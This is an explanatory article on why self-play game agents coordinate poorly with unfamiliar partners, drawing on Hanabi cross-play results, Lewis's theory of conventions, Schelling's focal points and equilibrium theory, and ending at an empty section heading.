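# Why Self-Play Agents Fail with Human Partners in Cooperative and Mixed-Motive Games

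## What are self-play, conventions and the card game Hanabi?

Self-play is a method of training a game-playing program in which one learner controls all the players and improves by playing with copies of itself. It requires only the rules and a score, with no teacher or record of human games. Self-play has produced some of the strongest game-playing programs, but in cooperative games an agent (a program that chooses actions) can reach a near-perfect score with its own copies and then do badly with any other partner, human or machine.

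Researchers have studied this failure mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that the French designer Antoine Bauza published in 2010. Players cannot see their own cards and help each other with a small number of hints. To do well, they must infer more from a hint than its literal content. But copies of one program can settle on interpretations that nobody else shares.

### Training by self-play

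A policy is a rule that determines what a player does, given everything the player has seen so far. The rule may involve chance, such as choosing one move 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. In most recent agents, the policy is a neural network that takes in an encoded description of the game and outputs a probability or an estimated value for every legal move. A joint policy consists of one policy for each player. If π₁ and π₂ are the policies of two partners, J(π₁, π₂) is their average score over many games, and self-play searches for the pair with the highest J.

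The search runs as a loop. The learner plays a batch of games, taking every seat. Each copy sees only what that player could legally see, and occasionally makes a random move to try options it does not yet favour. The training program scores the games, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights so that moves that led to better scores become more likely. The updated network then takes every seat in the next batch. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), who proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, trained one of their agents this way for 20 billion turns.

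Self-play took a program to master level in backgammon in the 1990s and later took programs past the best human players in chess and Go. Those are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses, and the guarantee that self-play offers there does not extend to cooperative games. In a cooperative game the learner has to coordinate with its partner, and in self-play that partner is always the learner's own latest version, so both pick up any new habit at the same moment. A high J therefore shows only that the two copies play well together.

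### The rules of Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players share one goal, which is to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards facing outwards, so that the partner sees them and the holder does not. The pair starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn a player does one of three things:

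- Give a hint. This spends a token. The player names one colour or one rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. Naming a colour or rank that the partner does not hold is against the rules.
- Discard a card face up and draw a replacement. This recovers a token, so a player cannot do it while the pair still has all eight.
- Play a card and draw a replacement. If the card is the next one its colour needs, it goes on the stack, and a 5 that completes a stack also returns a token. If it does not fit, it goes to the discard pile and the pair loses a life.

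The game ends when the pair completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when someone has drawn the last card and each player has then taken one more turn. Every card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25. Some cards have fewer copies than others, which makes discarding them riskier. Discarding the only red 5 lowers the maximum score by one point, and discarding both green 2s lowers it by four, because no higher green card can then be played.

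Players do not get enough hints to describe every card fully. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from tokens recovered by discarding, and four from completed stacks. Identifying a card usually takes one hint for its colour and another for its rank, and there are 25 cards to play. One hint can describe several cards at once, but 29 hints are still too few to identify them all.

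Published scores differ in how they treat a game that ends when the pair loses its third life. The game's rules give the pair zero, but much of the research counts the cards correctly played up to that point. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls the first method strict scoring and the second partial scoring. If a pair finishes five of ten games with 20 points and loses the other five on lives with 12 cards correctly played, its average is 16 under partial scoring and 10 under strict scoring.

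The scoring rule hardly matters for a pair close to perfection, since a strict average of 24 allows at most one lost game in 25. It matters a great deal for partners who misread each other, because they can easily lose a life by misreading a hint. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, keep the points when the lives run out and argue that this is better for studying unfamiliar partners. Their scores therefore cannot be compared with strict ones without a correction.

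### One hint, two meanings

Suppose Ana and Ben are playing and the only card on the table is a green 1. Ana sees that Ben's leftmost card is a green 2 and that his other four cards are not green. She spends a token, says "green" and points to the leftmost card. Ben now knows that this card is green and that the other four are not. This is grounded information, meaning that the rules guarantee it to be true, without any inference about why Ana acted as she did.

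From grounded information alone, Ben knows only that his card is green. There are ten green cards, and one is on the table. If he sees no others in Ana's hand or the discard pile, his card could be any of the remaining nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played, so there is a 2 in 9 chance, about 22 percent, that his card fits. If it doesn't, playing it would lose a life.

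Yet Ben may be right to play it. Ana chose this hint over the others she could have given, and Ben can also learn from why she chose it. Let *a* be the probability that she gives the hint when the card fits, and *b* the probability that she gives it when the card does not. After the hint, the chance that the card fits is 2a / (2a + 7b). If Ana hints "green" equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 2/9. If she is four times as likely to do it when the card fits, the chance rises to 8/15, a little over half. If she never does it when the card does not fit, Ben can be certain that it fits. The hint is the same in all three cases, so Ben needs to know Ana's policy to work out the chance.

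When Ana hints this way and Ben plays the card, they are following a convention that a colour hint on a single card means "play this". Another pair could use the same hint to mean "keep this card, we will need it" and use rank hints for cards to play. Either convention can work, but only if both players follow the same one. If Ana says "green" to protect Ben's green 5 and Ben takes it as an instruction to play, the pair loses a life and the only green 5 in the deck.

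Under a convention, not giving a hint can also carry information. If Ana reliably points out playable cards, Ben can infer something when she doesn't. Bard and colleagues conclude that a signal's value depends on the whole convention it belongs to, so an agent in training that tries one unfamiliar hint in one situation can badly misjudge what that hint would be worth if both players had adopted it.

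### Lewis's conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis of conventions in his 1969 book *Convention*. His analysis is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to the paper *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people's interests largely coincide and at least two different combinations of actions are equilibria. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to change their action.

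One of Lewis's examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for some years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents developed a regular practice in which the original caller rang back and the other party waited. A rule that the called party always rang back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well. The example resembles Hanabi because the two people do different things, and each action makes sense only because of the other.

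Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes, has five conditions. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
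5. everyone would have the same preference for some other regularity, incompatible with the first, if at least all but one conformed to that one.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Once in place, a convention sustains itself, because each person who follows it gives the others a reason to expect that people will keep following it.

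The fifth condition captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary, and philosophers have argued over how strictly to take it. Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending for instance on how likely a given solution was to emerge. Hanabi seems to support this view. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners point out playable cards in their first game, and that their partners confidently play cards they have only partly identified. Strangers can thus infer "I am telling you about this card because you can play it" by thinking about each other's purposes. "Green means discard your oldest card" would work equally well between two players who both knew it, but no stranger would guess it.

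When applied to trained agents, the word "convention" loses some of Lewis's conditions. A neural network that has learned to play its leftmost card after a green hint need not expect anything or know what its partner knows. Bard and colleagues use the word for interrelated parts of a policy and stress that their agents never encode conventions explicitly, so the word is a convenience for people describing the behaviour. A convention in this sense is still a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and a different regularity would have worked as well.

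### Schelling's focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without a convention or an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work gave Lewis the idea of a coordination problem, showed this with a set of puzzles. Schelling (1980), a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), reports the answers of what he called an unscientific sample. When people had to name heads or tails and match an unseen partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them picked at random would have matched about three times in four. When they had to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 out of 41 ticked the upper left corner. Asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City without having arranged it, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

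Schelling called such answers focal points. A focal point is an option that stands out and that each person expects the other to notice for the same reason. It must be conspicuous and unique, but it need not be better than the other options. What counts as conspicuous depends on who the people are, and Schelling noted that the New York result may reflect that his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Lewis built on this idea and called the property salience. On his account, a group may first reach a solution by agreement, salience or luck, and precedent then makes that solution the salient one the next time.

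Two agents trained separately by self-play have little of this to draw on. Hu and colleagues point out that focal points usually come from labels that mean something to both parties because of a shared past, and they define their own problem so that no such labels exist. Chance in the early rounds of training can then settle the choice between equally good conventions. Brian Skyrms found a similar process in models of evolving populations, where signalling systems emerge without any salience and the starting mix of behaviours decides which one wins. Running the same training program again with different random starting weights may well produce a different convention.

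### Partners from outside the training run

Cross-play tests this directly. Researchers train several agents separately with the same method, pair each with all the others, and average the scores of the mixed pairs. Hu and colleagues, who used the test in Hanabi, trained twelve agents per method and had every pair play 10,000 games. In a grid of the results, the diagonal shows each agent's score with itself, and the other cells show the cross-play scores. The test is easy to run because it involves no people. Hu and colleagues treat a good result as a necessary condition for playing well with humans, because they reason that agents that cannot coordinate with others trained the same way are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else.

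Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an independently trained partner without practising together or agreeing beforehand on how to play. Hu and colleagues introduce it with a scenario in which several teams build agents that must later work together, such as self-driving cars from different firms that meet in traffic. The teams may agree beforehand on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces. The agents then meet once, with no record of each other's behaviour and no time to adapt. This setting assumes that the game is common knowledge among the agents, and *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) argues that this assumption may be unrealistic for agents that meet in the real world.

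Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem. Peter Stone and colleagues posed it in 2010 as building an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions: the team cannot coordinate in advance, the learner cannot change how its teammates behave, and everyone on the team shares an objective, although some may also have private goals that do not conflict with it. The survey's running example is a pick-up football match among strangers. Agents built for this task typically watch their teammates, infer what type of player each one is, and adjust.

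Hu and colleagues distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork by who the partner is and how much of its behaviour the agent sees. In zero-shot coordination, the partner has also been trained to play with strangers, and the agent sees none of its play beforehand. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be any player, including one with strange private conventions, and the agent usually sees some of its behaviour. For example, the ad hoc test that Bard and colleagues propose for Hanabi lets the agent study ten games that its future teammates played among themselves. Mirsky and colleagues instead class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive identical rewards.

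People do not fit the zero-shot definition well, although Hu and colleagues name them as the partners they ultimately have in mind. A human player was not produced by a learning method and brings habits from other games and other partners. Strictly speaking, that player is an ad hoc teammate, and a high cross-play score predicts success with them only to the extent that their habits match what the training method produces.

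## Why does the score settle good play in a two-player contest but not in a cooperative game?

Self-play worked in chess and Go because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which an agent that reaches an equilibrium does no worse on average against any opponent than against its own copy. In a cooperative game, a perfect score with a copy is the best the agent can get with anyone, and it may score far lower with other partners.

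### What an equilibrium guarantees in a zero-sum game

Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when she follows policy x and her opponent follows policy y. The opponent receives −u(x, y), so she wants u to be large and he wants it to be small. Both may randomize. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value v:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

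On the left side of the equation, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent picks the reply that is worst for her. On the right side, he commits first and she picks her best reply. The two sides are equal, so neither player does worse by committing first. She therefore has a policy that earns at least v on average against every opponent, and he has one that keeps her average to at most v.

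A pair of policies (x, y) is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, this means that u(a, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, b) for all policies a and b, where u is the first player's payoff. The right-hand inequality guarantees that this payoff does not fall if the opponent switches from y to any other policy b, so y is the hardest opponent that x can face.

When the rules favour neither side, or the players take turns in each seat, a player who follows an equilibrium policy does not lose on average to anyone. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. In more complex games, opponents make mistakes that the equilibrium player profits from.

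Self-play can find such a policy if the learning rule is sound. A learner that always switched to whatever beat its latest copy would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Counterfactual regret minimization, which poker programs have used for years, avoids this because the average of all its policies during training converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

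### Why separately found equilibria fit together

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and two training runs may find different ones. Suppose one run finds (x, y) and another finds (x′, y′). Then:

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

Each step follows from the fact that someone is already playing a best response:

- u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′), because y is the second player's best response to x and he cannot lower u by switching to y′.
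- u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′), because x′ is the first player's best response to y′.
- u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y), because y′ is the second player's best response to x′.
- u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y), because x is the first player's best response to y.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. The pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Against y′, the first player can get at most u(x′, y′), which x already achieves. Against x, the second player cannot push u below u(x, y), which y′ already achieves. The same argument works for (x′, y).

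In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called this property interchangeability and noted that two-person zero-sum games always have it. So if separate self-play runs each reach an equilibrium, their agents get the same result against each other as against their own copies.

### Driving on the left or the right

Now take two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each keeps to the left or to the right, and both receive the same payoff:

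| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 1 |

"Both left" and "both right" are equilibria that each score a perfect 1, but a left-driver from one pair and a right-driver from the other score 0 together. The proof fails because the second player now also wants u to be high, which reverses two of the four inequalities. With x and y both "left" and x′ and y′ both "right", the chain becomes 1 ≥ 0 ≤ 1 ≥ 0 ≤ 1, so the numbers need not be equal.

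Nash's paper contains a harsher version in which a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −10. He classed it as unsolvable because one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from a different equilibrium do not together form an equilibrium.

A driver can still guarantee an average of 1/2 against any partner in the driving game by tossing a coin. But this is half of what the pair could earn, and in Nash's version the coin toss earns −4.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, the policy with the best worst case is also an equilibrium policy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that this need not be true in other games, so a player may have to choose between a guaranteed score and a higher one that depends on the partner.

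The loss from pairing agents from different training runs grows with the number of conventions. Suppose a game has k equally good conventions, any two different ones score 0 together, and each run settles on one of them at random with equal probability. Every run then gets a perfect score in self-play, but two runs agree with probability 1/k, so the expected cross-play score is 1/k of the maximum. That is a half with two conventions and a tenth with ten. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two conventions, in which robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right to avoid each other crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

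If some conventions are more likely than others, the expected cross-play score is the sum of their squared probabilities. When runs settle on "left" 90 percent of the time, the score is 0.82. A method that always settled on the same convention would get a perfect cross-play score, even if no human driver used that convention.

When the players have different roles, two pairs can be mixed in two ways. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines the cross-play score of joint policies A and B as the average score of the two mixtures, ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)], where A₁ is the policy that A gives to the first player. In the Oberlin telephone example, let A be "the caller rings back" and B be "the called party rings back". In one mixture both people ring and get a busy signal, and in the other both wait.

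Signalling games allow far more conventions than driving does. In one that Lewis discussed, one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other must choose the action that suits the state. With five equally likely states and five signals, there are 120 ways to give each state its own signal, and any of them scores perfectly if both players use it. Players from two random runs usually agree on at least one signal by luck, but on average they get only one state in five right, the same as if the receiver ignored the signals and guessed.

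### What the score of a pair leaves open

J(π₁, π₂) correctly measures how well π₁ and π₂ play together. If it equals the highest score the game allows, then J(π₁, ρ) ≤ J(π₁, π₂) for every other partner ρ, but the pair's score puts no lower limit on J(π₁, ρ). With some partners π₁ may get the lowest score the game allows, as when a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right.

More computation does not help, because training has already found one of the game's several maxima. More precise measurement does not help either, because "both left" and "both right" score exactly 1. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. Their clearest example is a cooperative game with free-form messages, in which an agent that learns by self-play alone will almost certainly not end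 up using English.

The philosophy paper *Convention for One* describes a human counterpart. Kate takes a pill at night but forgets by morning whether she took it, so she starts tipping over the medicine bottle to show that she has. The earlier and later Kate coordinate perfectly. She could just as well have given the upright bottle that meaning, and nobody else in the house could read the sign.

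Two better-known training faults can look similar. A score is noisy when it comes from too few games, and playing more games fixes it. A reward is misspecified when it encourages behavior the designers did not want, as when a cleaning robot earns points for each mess it removes and learns to make messes. Anyone can spot this second fault by watching the agent play with copies of itself. By contrast, two cars that both drive on the left pass each other safely, as their designers wanted, and the trouble appears only when one meets a car that drives on the right.

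*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes self-play's failure as a mismatch between the training objective and the test. The natural correction is to average J(π, ρ) over the partners the agent will actually meet, but the rules of the game do not specify who they are. If 60 percent of drivers keep left, keeping left scores 0.6 and keeping right scores 0.4, and a designer can learn the 60 percent figure only by observing drivers.

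### Conflicting interests and third players

The same problem arises when interests coincide only in part. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) illustrates this with Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but the wife prefers opera and the husband prefers football. If both go to the opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If both go to the football, he gets 3 and she gets 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, but if she follows the opera equilibrium and he follows the football one, they go to different places and both get 0.

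There is a third equilibrium, in which each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then meet 48 percent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get if both went to the other's favourite. If they could both see one coin toss and go to the opera on heads and the football on tails, they would average 2.5 each. The economist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights as an everyday case. Both players must see the same signal and interpret it the same way, and that interpretation is itself a convention.

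A third player removes the guarantee even if all payoffs add up to zero. Ganzfried and colleagues show this by adding a dummy player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. In the driving game, the dummy would lose 2 whenever the drivers matched. The game would then be zero-sum, but the drivers would have the same problem as before. The proof of interchangeability relied on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, a change by one opponent can hurt the first player and benefit someone else.

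Brown and Sandholm give a less artificial case, the Lemonade Stand Game. Three players each choose a spot on the shore of a round island, and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player computes an equilibrium independently and takes a spot from it, the three are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

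*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) analyses a version with twelve spots and payoffs that add up to 24 a day, so an equal share is 8. If two players always stand on opposite sides of the island, the third gets 6 wherever it stands, and the other two share 18. Because the other two may team up in this way, no policy can guarantee a player an equal share.

The guarantee does not generally hold for games between two teams. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) cites a proof by Schulman and Vazirani that such games need not have a unique value. Self-play still succeeded in Dota 2, a video game between two teams. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that teammates shared all their information, which made each team equivalent to a single player.

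Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee. Pluribus computed its basic strategy by self-play and beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although its algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in that game. Ganzfried and colleagues tested an exact equilibrium policy against ten programs from a class project in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a four-card deck. The equilibrium policy came first, with a total payoff of about 281,000 chips, compared with about 254,000 for the runner-up.

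That result comes from one small game against student programs, and the researchers first had to choose among infinitely many equilibria. Both results still make sense if poker players gain little by cooperating, because they then have few conventions to get wrong. Self-play does much worse in Diplomacy, where seven players need allies.

### Would a better player adapt?

People often solve coordination problems on the spot. Two strangers who step the same way in a corridor sort it out within a second or two. An agent that fails with new partners may therefore not be good enough yet, and a stronger one might work out each partner's convention and follow it.

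Adapting to a partner cannot help if the players meet only once and choose at the same moment. Every policy scores 1/2 on average with a driver who is equally likely to keep left or right, because there is no earlier behavior to adapt to.

If players meet repeatedly and mistakes do little harm, adapting works well. Treutlein and colleagues describe a method that Craig Boutilier published in 1999, in which players choose at random among the best actions until they happen to match. If two drivers then stay with the choice that worked, they mismatch once on average and score about 99 over 100 meetings. The randomness is necessary because if each driver instead copied the other's last choice, they would swap sides after a mismatch and never match.

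Both drivers also have to follow the same rule for adapting. Treutlein and colleagues construct a two-round game in which players who match in the first round can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other one. The two rules score equally well in self-play, though most people would probably find repeating more natural. If one player repeats and the other switches after they match in the first round, they always fail in the second.

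With Nash's payoffs of 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch, drivers using the same random search score 11 points less on average than a pair that matches from the start. Their total still averages 89 points over 100 meetings, but over ten it averages about −1, slightly worse than if they had stayed at home.

Sometimes a single mistake does permanent damage. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which Alice and Bob earn 2 points a round if they match on either of two actions, and Bob also has a safe action that always earns 1. Bob has one of the two actions in mind, and the first time Alice fails to match it, he switches permanently to the safe action. If she knew which action he had in mind, she would average 2. Since she doesn't, her first move is wrong half the time, and the best average she can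 guarantee whichever action he has in mind is 1.5, however long they play.

Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such an unforgiving partner may seem unrealistic, but think a player might well retreat to safe play after a surprise. Their main theorem therefore covers forgiving partners, with whom any fixed action earns the same long-run average regardless of what happened before. Even then, no learning algorithm can guarantee that it will do as well with every such partner as the best fixed action would have.

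For each algorithm Alice might use, the proof constructs a Bob with whom it does badly. If she keeps experimenting, Bob acts at random until she has stuck with one action for longer than she is likely to, so she sees only random actions. If she settles on an action early, Bob may be a partner who would have coordinated only on a different one. In a game with ten actions that pays 1 for a match, the guaranteed shortfall is about 0.32 points a round.

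This is a worst case. Real partners do not plan their behaviour around one particular algorithm, and against some algorithms no computer could carry out the behaviour the proof requires. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable partner. But ordinary learners can cause a milder form of this problem. A partner who plays the best response to Alice's average past behaviour takes longer to change its choice as the game goes on. After 100 rounds of "left", it takes more than 100 rounds of "right" to change that partner's choice.

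Hanabi players can adapt to each other somewhat, because they see more of each other's habits with every turn. But testing a guess about a hint can lose the team a life or the last copy of a card. By the time a player has seen enough hints to read them reliably, much of the deck may be gone.

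## What happens when self-play Hanabi agents change partners?

Hanabi agents trained around 2019 and 2020 could not study a new partner before playing, and they followed the same fixed policy with everyone. The better agents scored more than 20 of the 25 points with copies of themselves, but many scored close to zero with agents from other training runs.

### Self-play scores in the Hanabi Challenge

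Bard and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA), which has a memory of the game so far, played 20 billion turns. Rainbow, whose design comes from work on Atari video games, played 100 million turns and receives only the current position and the last move as input. They also reported scores for the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), which uses the acting player's policy to work out what each move reveals about the hidden cards.

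For comparison they ran four bots whose rules programmers had written by hand. These are the average self-play scores under strict scoring:

| | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (learned) | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA (learned) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD (learned) | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
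| FireFlower | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

BAD had the best two-player score and got a perfect 25 in 58.6 percent of its games. With three or more players, every hand-written bot beat both learning agents. The table shows only the best run of each learning method, but of the 50 ACHA agents Bard and colleagues trained separately for two players, about a third were stuck below 15 points.

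### Pairing agents from different runs

Bard and colleagues then took the ten best separately trained ACHA agents, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored 20 or more with its own copy. The averages fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored essentially zero with everyone but themselves. Under strict scoring, an average that low most likely means the pair lost its third life in almost every game. In the four-player test, one agent joined three copies of another, and the scores collapsed in the same way.

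A stronger training method did not help when agents changed partners. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) addresses a problem in learning to signal. An agent in training makes some moves at random, and its partner cannot tell these from the deliberate ones, so every move is harder to interpret. The paper's method, SAD, also shows the partner which move the agent rated best. SAD set a new record for learning methods in self-play with two to five players.

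Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. Hu and colleagues let a pair keep its points when it ran out of lives, so strict scoring, which gives such games zero, could only lower the 2.52 average.

They also trained 12 agents using SAD with an added task, in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. These agents averaged 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 in cross-play. Adding the task changed the self-play average by only 0.12 points but raised the cross-play average by 15, an improvement that self-play scores alone would not have shown.

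The cross-play score of SAD also depends heavily on which agents are in the pool:

- Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, paired thirteen SAD agents that Hu and colleagues had published. The self-play average was again 23.97, but the cross-play average was 6.26.
- Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their random starts. These averaged 14.12 in cross-play.
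- Hu and colleagues used one agent from Hu and Foerster's original release that scored 20.99 with agents differing from it only in the random start. They had picked it for its high cross-play score, and it still did badly with people.

A figure such as 2.52 therefore depends on both the method and the particular set of agents. Agents with the same network design and training settings are more alike, which may explain much of the range. Self-play scores are higher than cross-play scores in all of these pools, by about 3 points to more than 21.

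### How researchers read an agent's conventions

Because trained networks do not encode conventions explicitly, researchers have to infer them from play. A two-player game has twenty possible moves: five discards, five plays, five colour hints and five rank hints. Researchers let an agent play many games with a copy of itself and calculate how often each reply follows each move. In the resulting table, called a response matrix, a row with one large number suggests a convention.

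One of the ACHA agents in the Hanabi Challenge discarded its fourth card 37 to 45 percent of the time after a colour hint, whichever colour its partner named, compared with about 10 percent of turns overall. In that pair, a colour hint mostly meant "throw away your fourth card". Another ACHA agent with a similar score used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

Hu and colleagues compared the SAD agent that did best in cross-play with its worst partner. The first agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When the first agent gives this hint because its partner's first card is useless, the partner plays its second card instead, and the pair may lose a life. When the partner gives the hint because the first agent's second card is ready to play, the first agent discards its first card, which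 may be the last copy of a card the pair needs.

A response matrix averages over thousands of positions, so it can miss a convention that applies only in certain situations. It also covers only the next move. Yu and colleagues used a broader measure, which is how often an agent's training partner would have made the same move as a new partner in the positions that arise when the agent plays with the new partner. They calculated this share for every pairing of 30 agents from three self-play methods. The cross-play score rose almost linearly with it, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91.

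This supports the view that agents fail with new partners because those partners act differently from the ones they trained with. But the measure counts every difference equally, whether it is a harmless choice of which useless card to discard or a misread hint that loses the team a life.

### Conventions that programmers wrote by hand

Private codes can also be designed rather than learned. HatBot, which plays only the five-player game, uses a trick from logic puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hats. Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, which gives eight numbered options. The player giving the hint works out the best option for each of the other four players, adds up the four numbers, and keeps the remainder after dividing by eight. That player can name a colour or a rank to any of the four others, so there are eight kinds of hint, and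 the choice of kind conveys the remainder.

Suppose the recommendations for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are numbers 2, 5, 0 and 7. They add up to 14, so the hint signals 6, the remainder after dividing by 8. Ben sees everyone's cards but his own, so he can work out the other three recommendations, which add up to 9. His own must be 5, the only number from 0 to 7 that gives a remainder of 6 when added to 9. Ana, Carla and Dev can work out theirs the same way, so one hint tells all four players what to do.

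WTFWThat uses a similar code to transmit information about the cards themselves. With five players, it got a perfect score in 91.5 percent of games. With two players, where there is only one listener, it averaged just 19.45 points.

HatBots do not use a hint's literal meaning in their arithmetic. If a stranger joined four HatBots and told one of them "this card is red", all four would decode a number the stranger never meant to send, and they would act on it. Bard and colleagues did not test this, but they assumed that such bots would do as badly with other partners as the learning agents had.

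SmartBot keeps track of what each player can infer from the others' moves. Its deductions are valid only if everyone follows SmartBot's own policy. When a partner does not, SmartBot can rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards. In games with ACHA agents, the program crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot treats as impossible. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the pairs then scored zero.

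Some other hand-written bots cooperate well with bots designed by different people. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, rebuilt seven simple bots that mostly act on grounded information. Typically they play a card known to be safe, discard one known to be useless, or hint at a card the partner can play. Four of them, IGGI, Outer, VDB and Piers, scored between 14.9 and 17.2 when paired with one another. These four lose little when they change partners, though even the best of them, Piers, scores only about 17 with its own copy, well below SmartBot's 22.99.

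### Why the Rainbow agents agreed

Bard and colleagues found that Rainbow, unlike the other learning agents, ended up with nearly the same strategy in separate runs. After a hint naming the 1s, the partner played its newest card 50 percent of the time in one run and 54 percent in another. After a hint naming the 2s, it did so 52 and 48 percent of the time. The Rainbow agents gave colour hints three to four times less often than ACHA did, and they found no sign that any particular colour had a special meaning.

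Two features of Rainbow may explain why separately trained agents learn similar strategies. It has no memory of moves before the last one, so it can't learn conventions that depend on them and has far fewer strategies available. It also makes many random moves at the very start of training, when it loses every game. Its estimates of each move's value all fall towards zero, so separate runs may in effect start learning from the same point.

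Canaan and colleagues tested five Rainbow agents of their own. The agents scored between 17.8 and 19.2 in self-play and between 18.3 and 19.3 with each other, so cross-play among them showed no problem with new partners. But with the seven simple bots, each agent averaged only 3.7 to 4.7 points. Two of those bots play so badly that they score almost nothing with anyone. Excluding them raises the averages to only 5.2 to 6.5, far below what the better bots score with one another.

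The five agents were designed with the same narrow memory and the same way of starting, and they arrived at the same conventions. This made them compatible with each other but did not enable them to cooperate with players who used different conventions. A high cross-play score can therefore come from a restriction that all the agents share.

Canaan and colleagues also trained a Rainbow agent with IGGI as its only partner. It scored 11 points with IGGI but 0.4 with a copy of itself. They suggest this happened because IGGI plays only cards it is certain about. The agent could give misleading hints without being punished for them, while also learning to expect that every hint it received pointed to a playable card. Two copies would then give each other misleading hints and believe them. So an agent can also depend too much on a training partner other than its own copy.

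### Scores in 2025 and 2026

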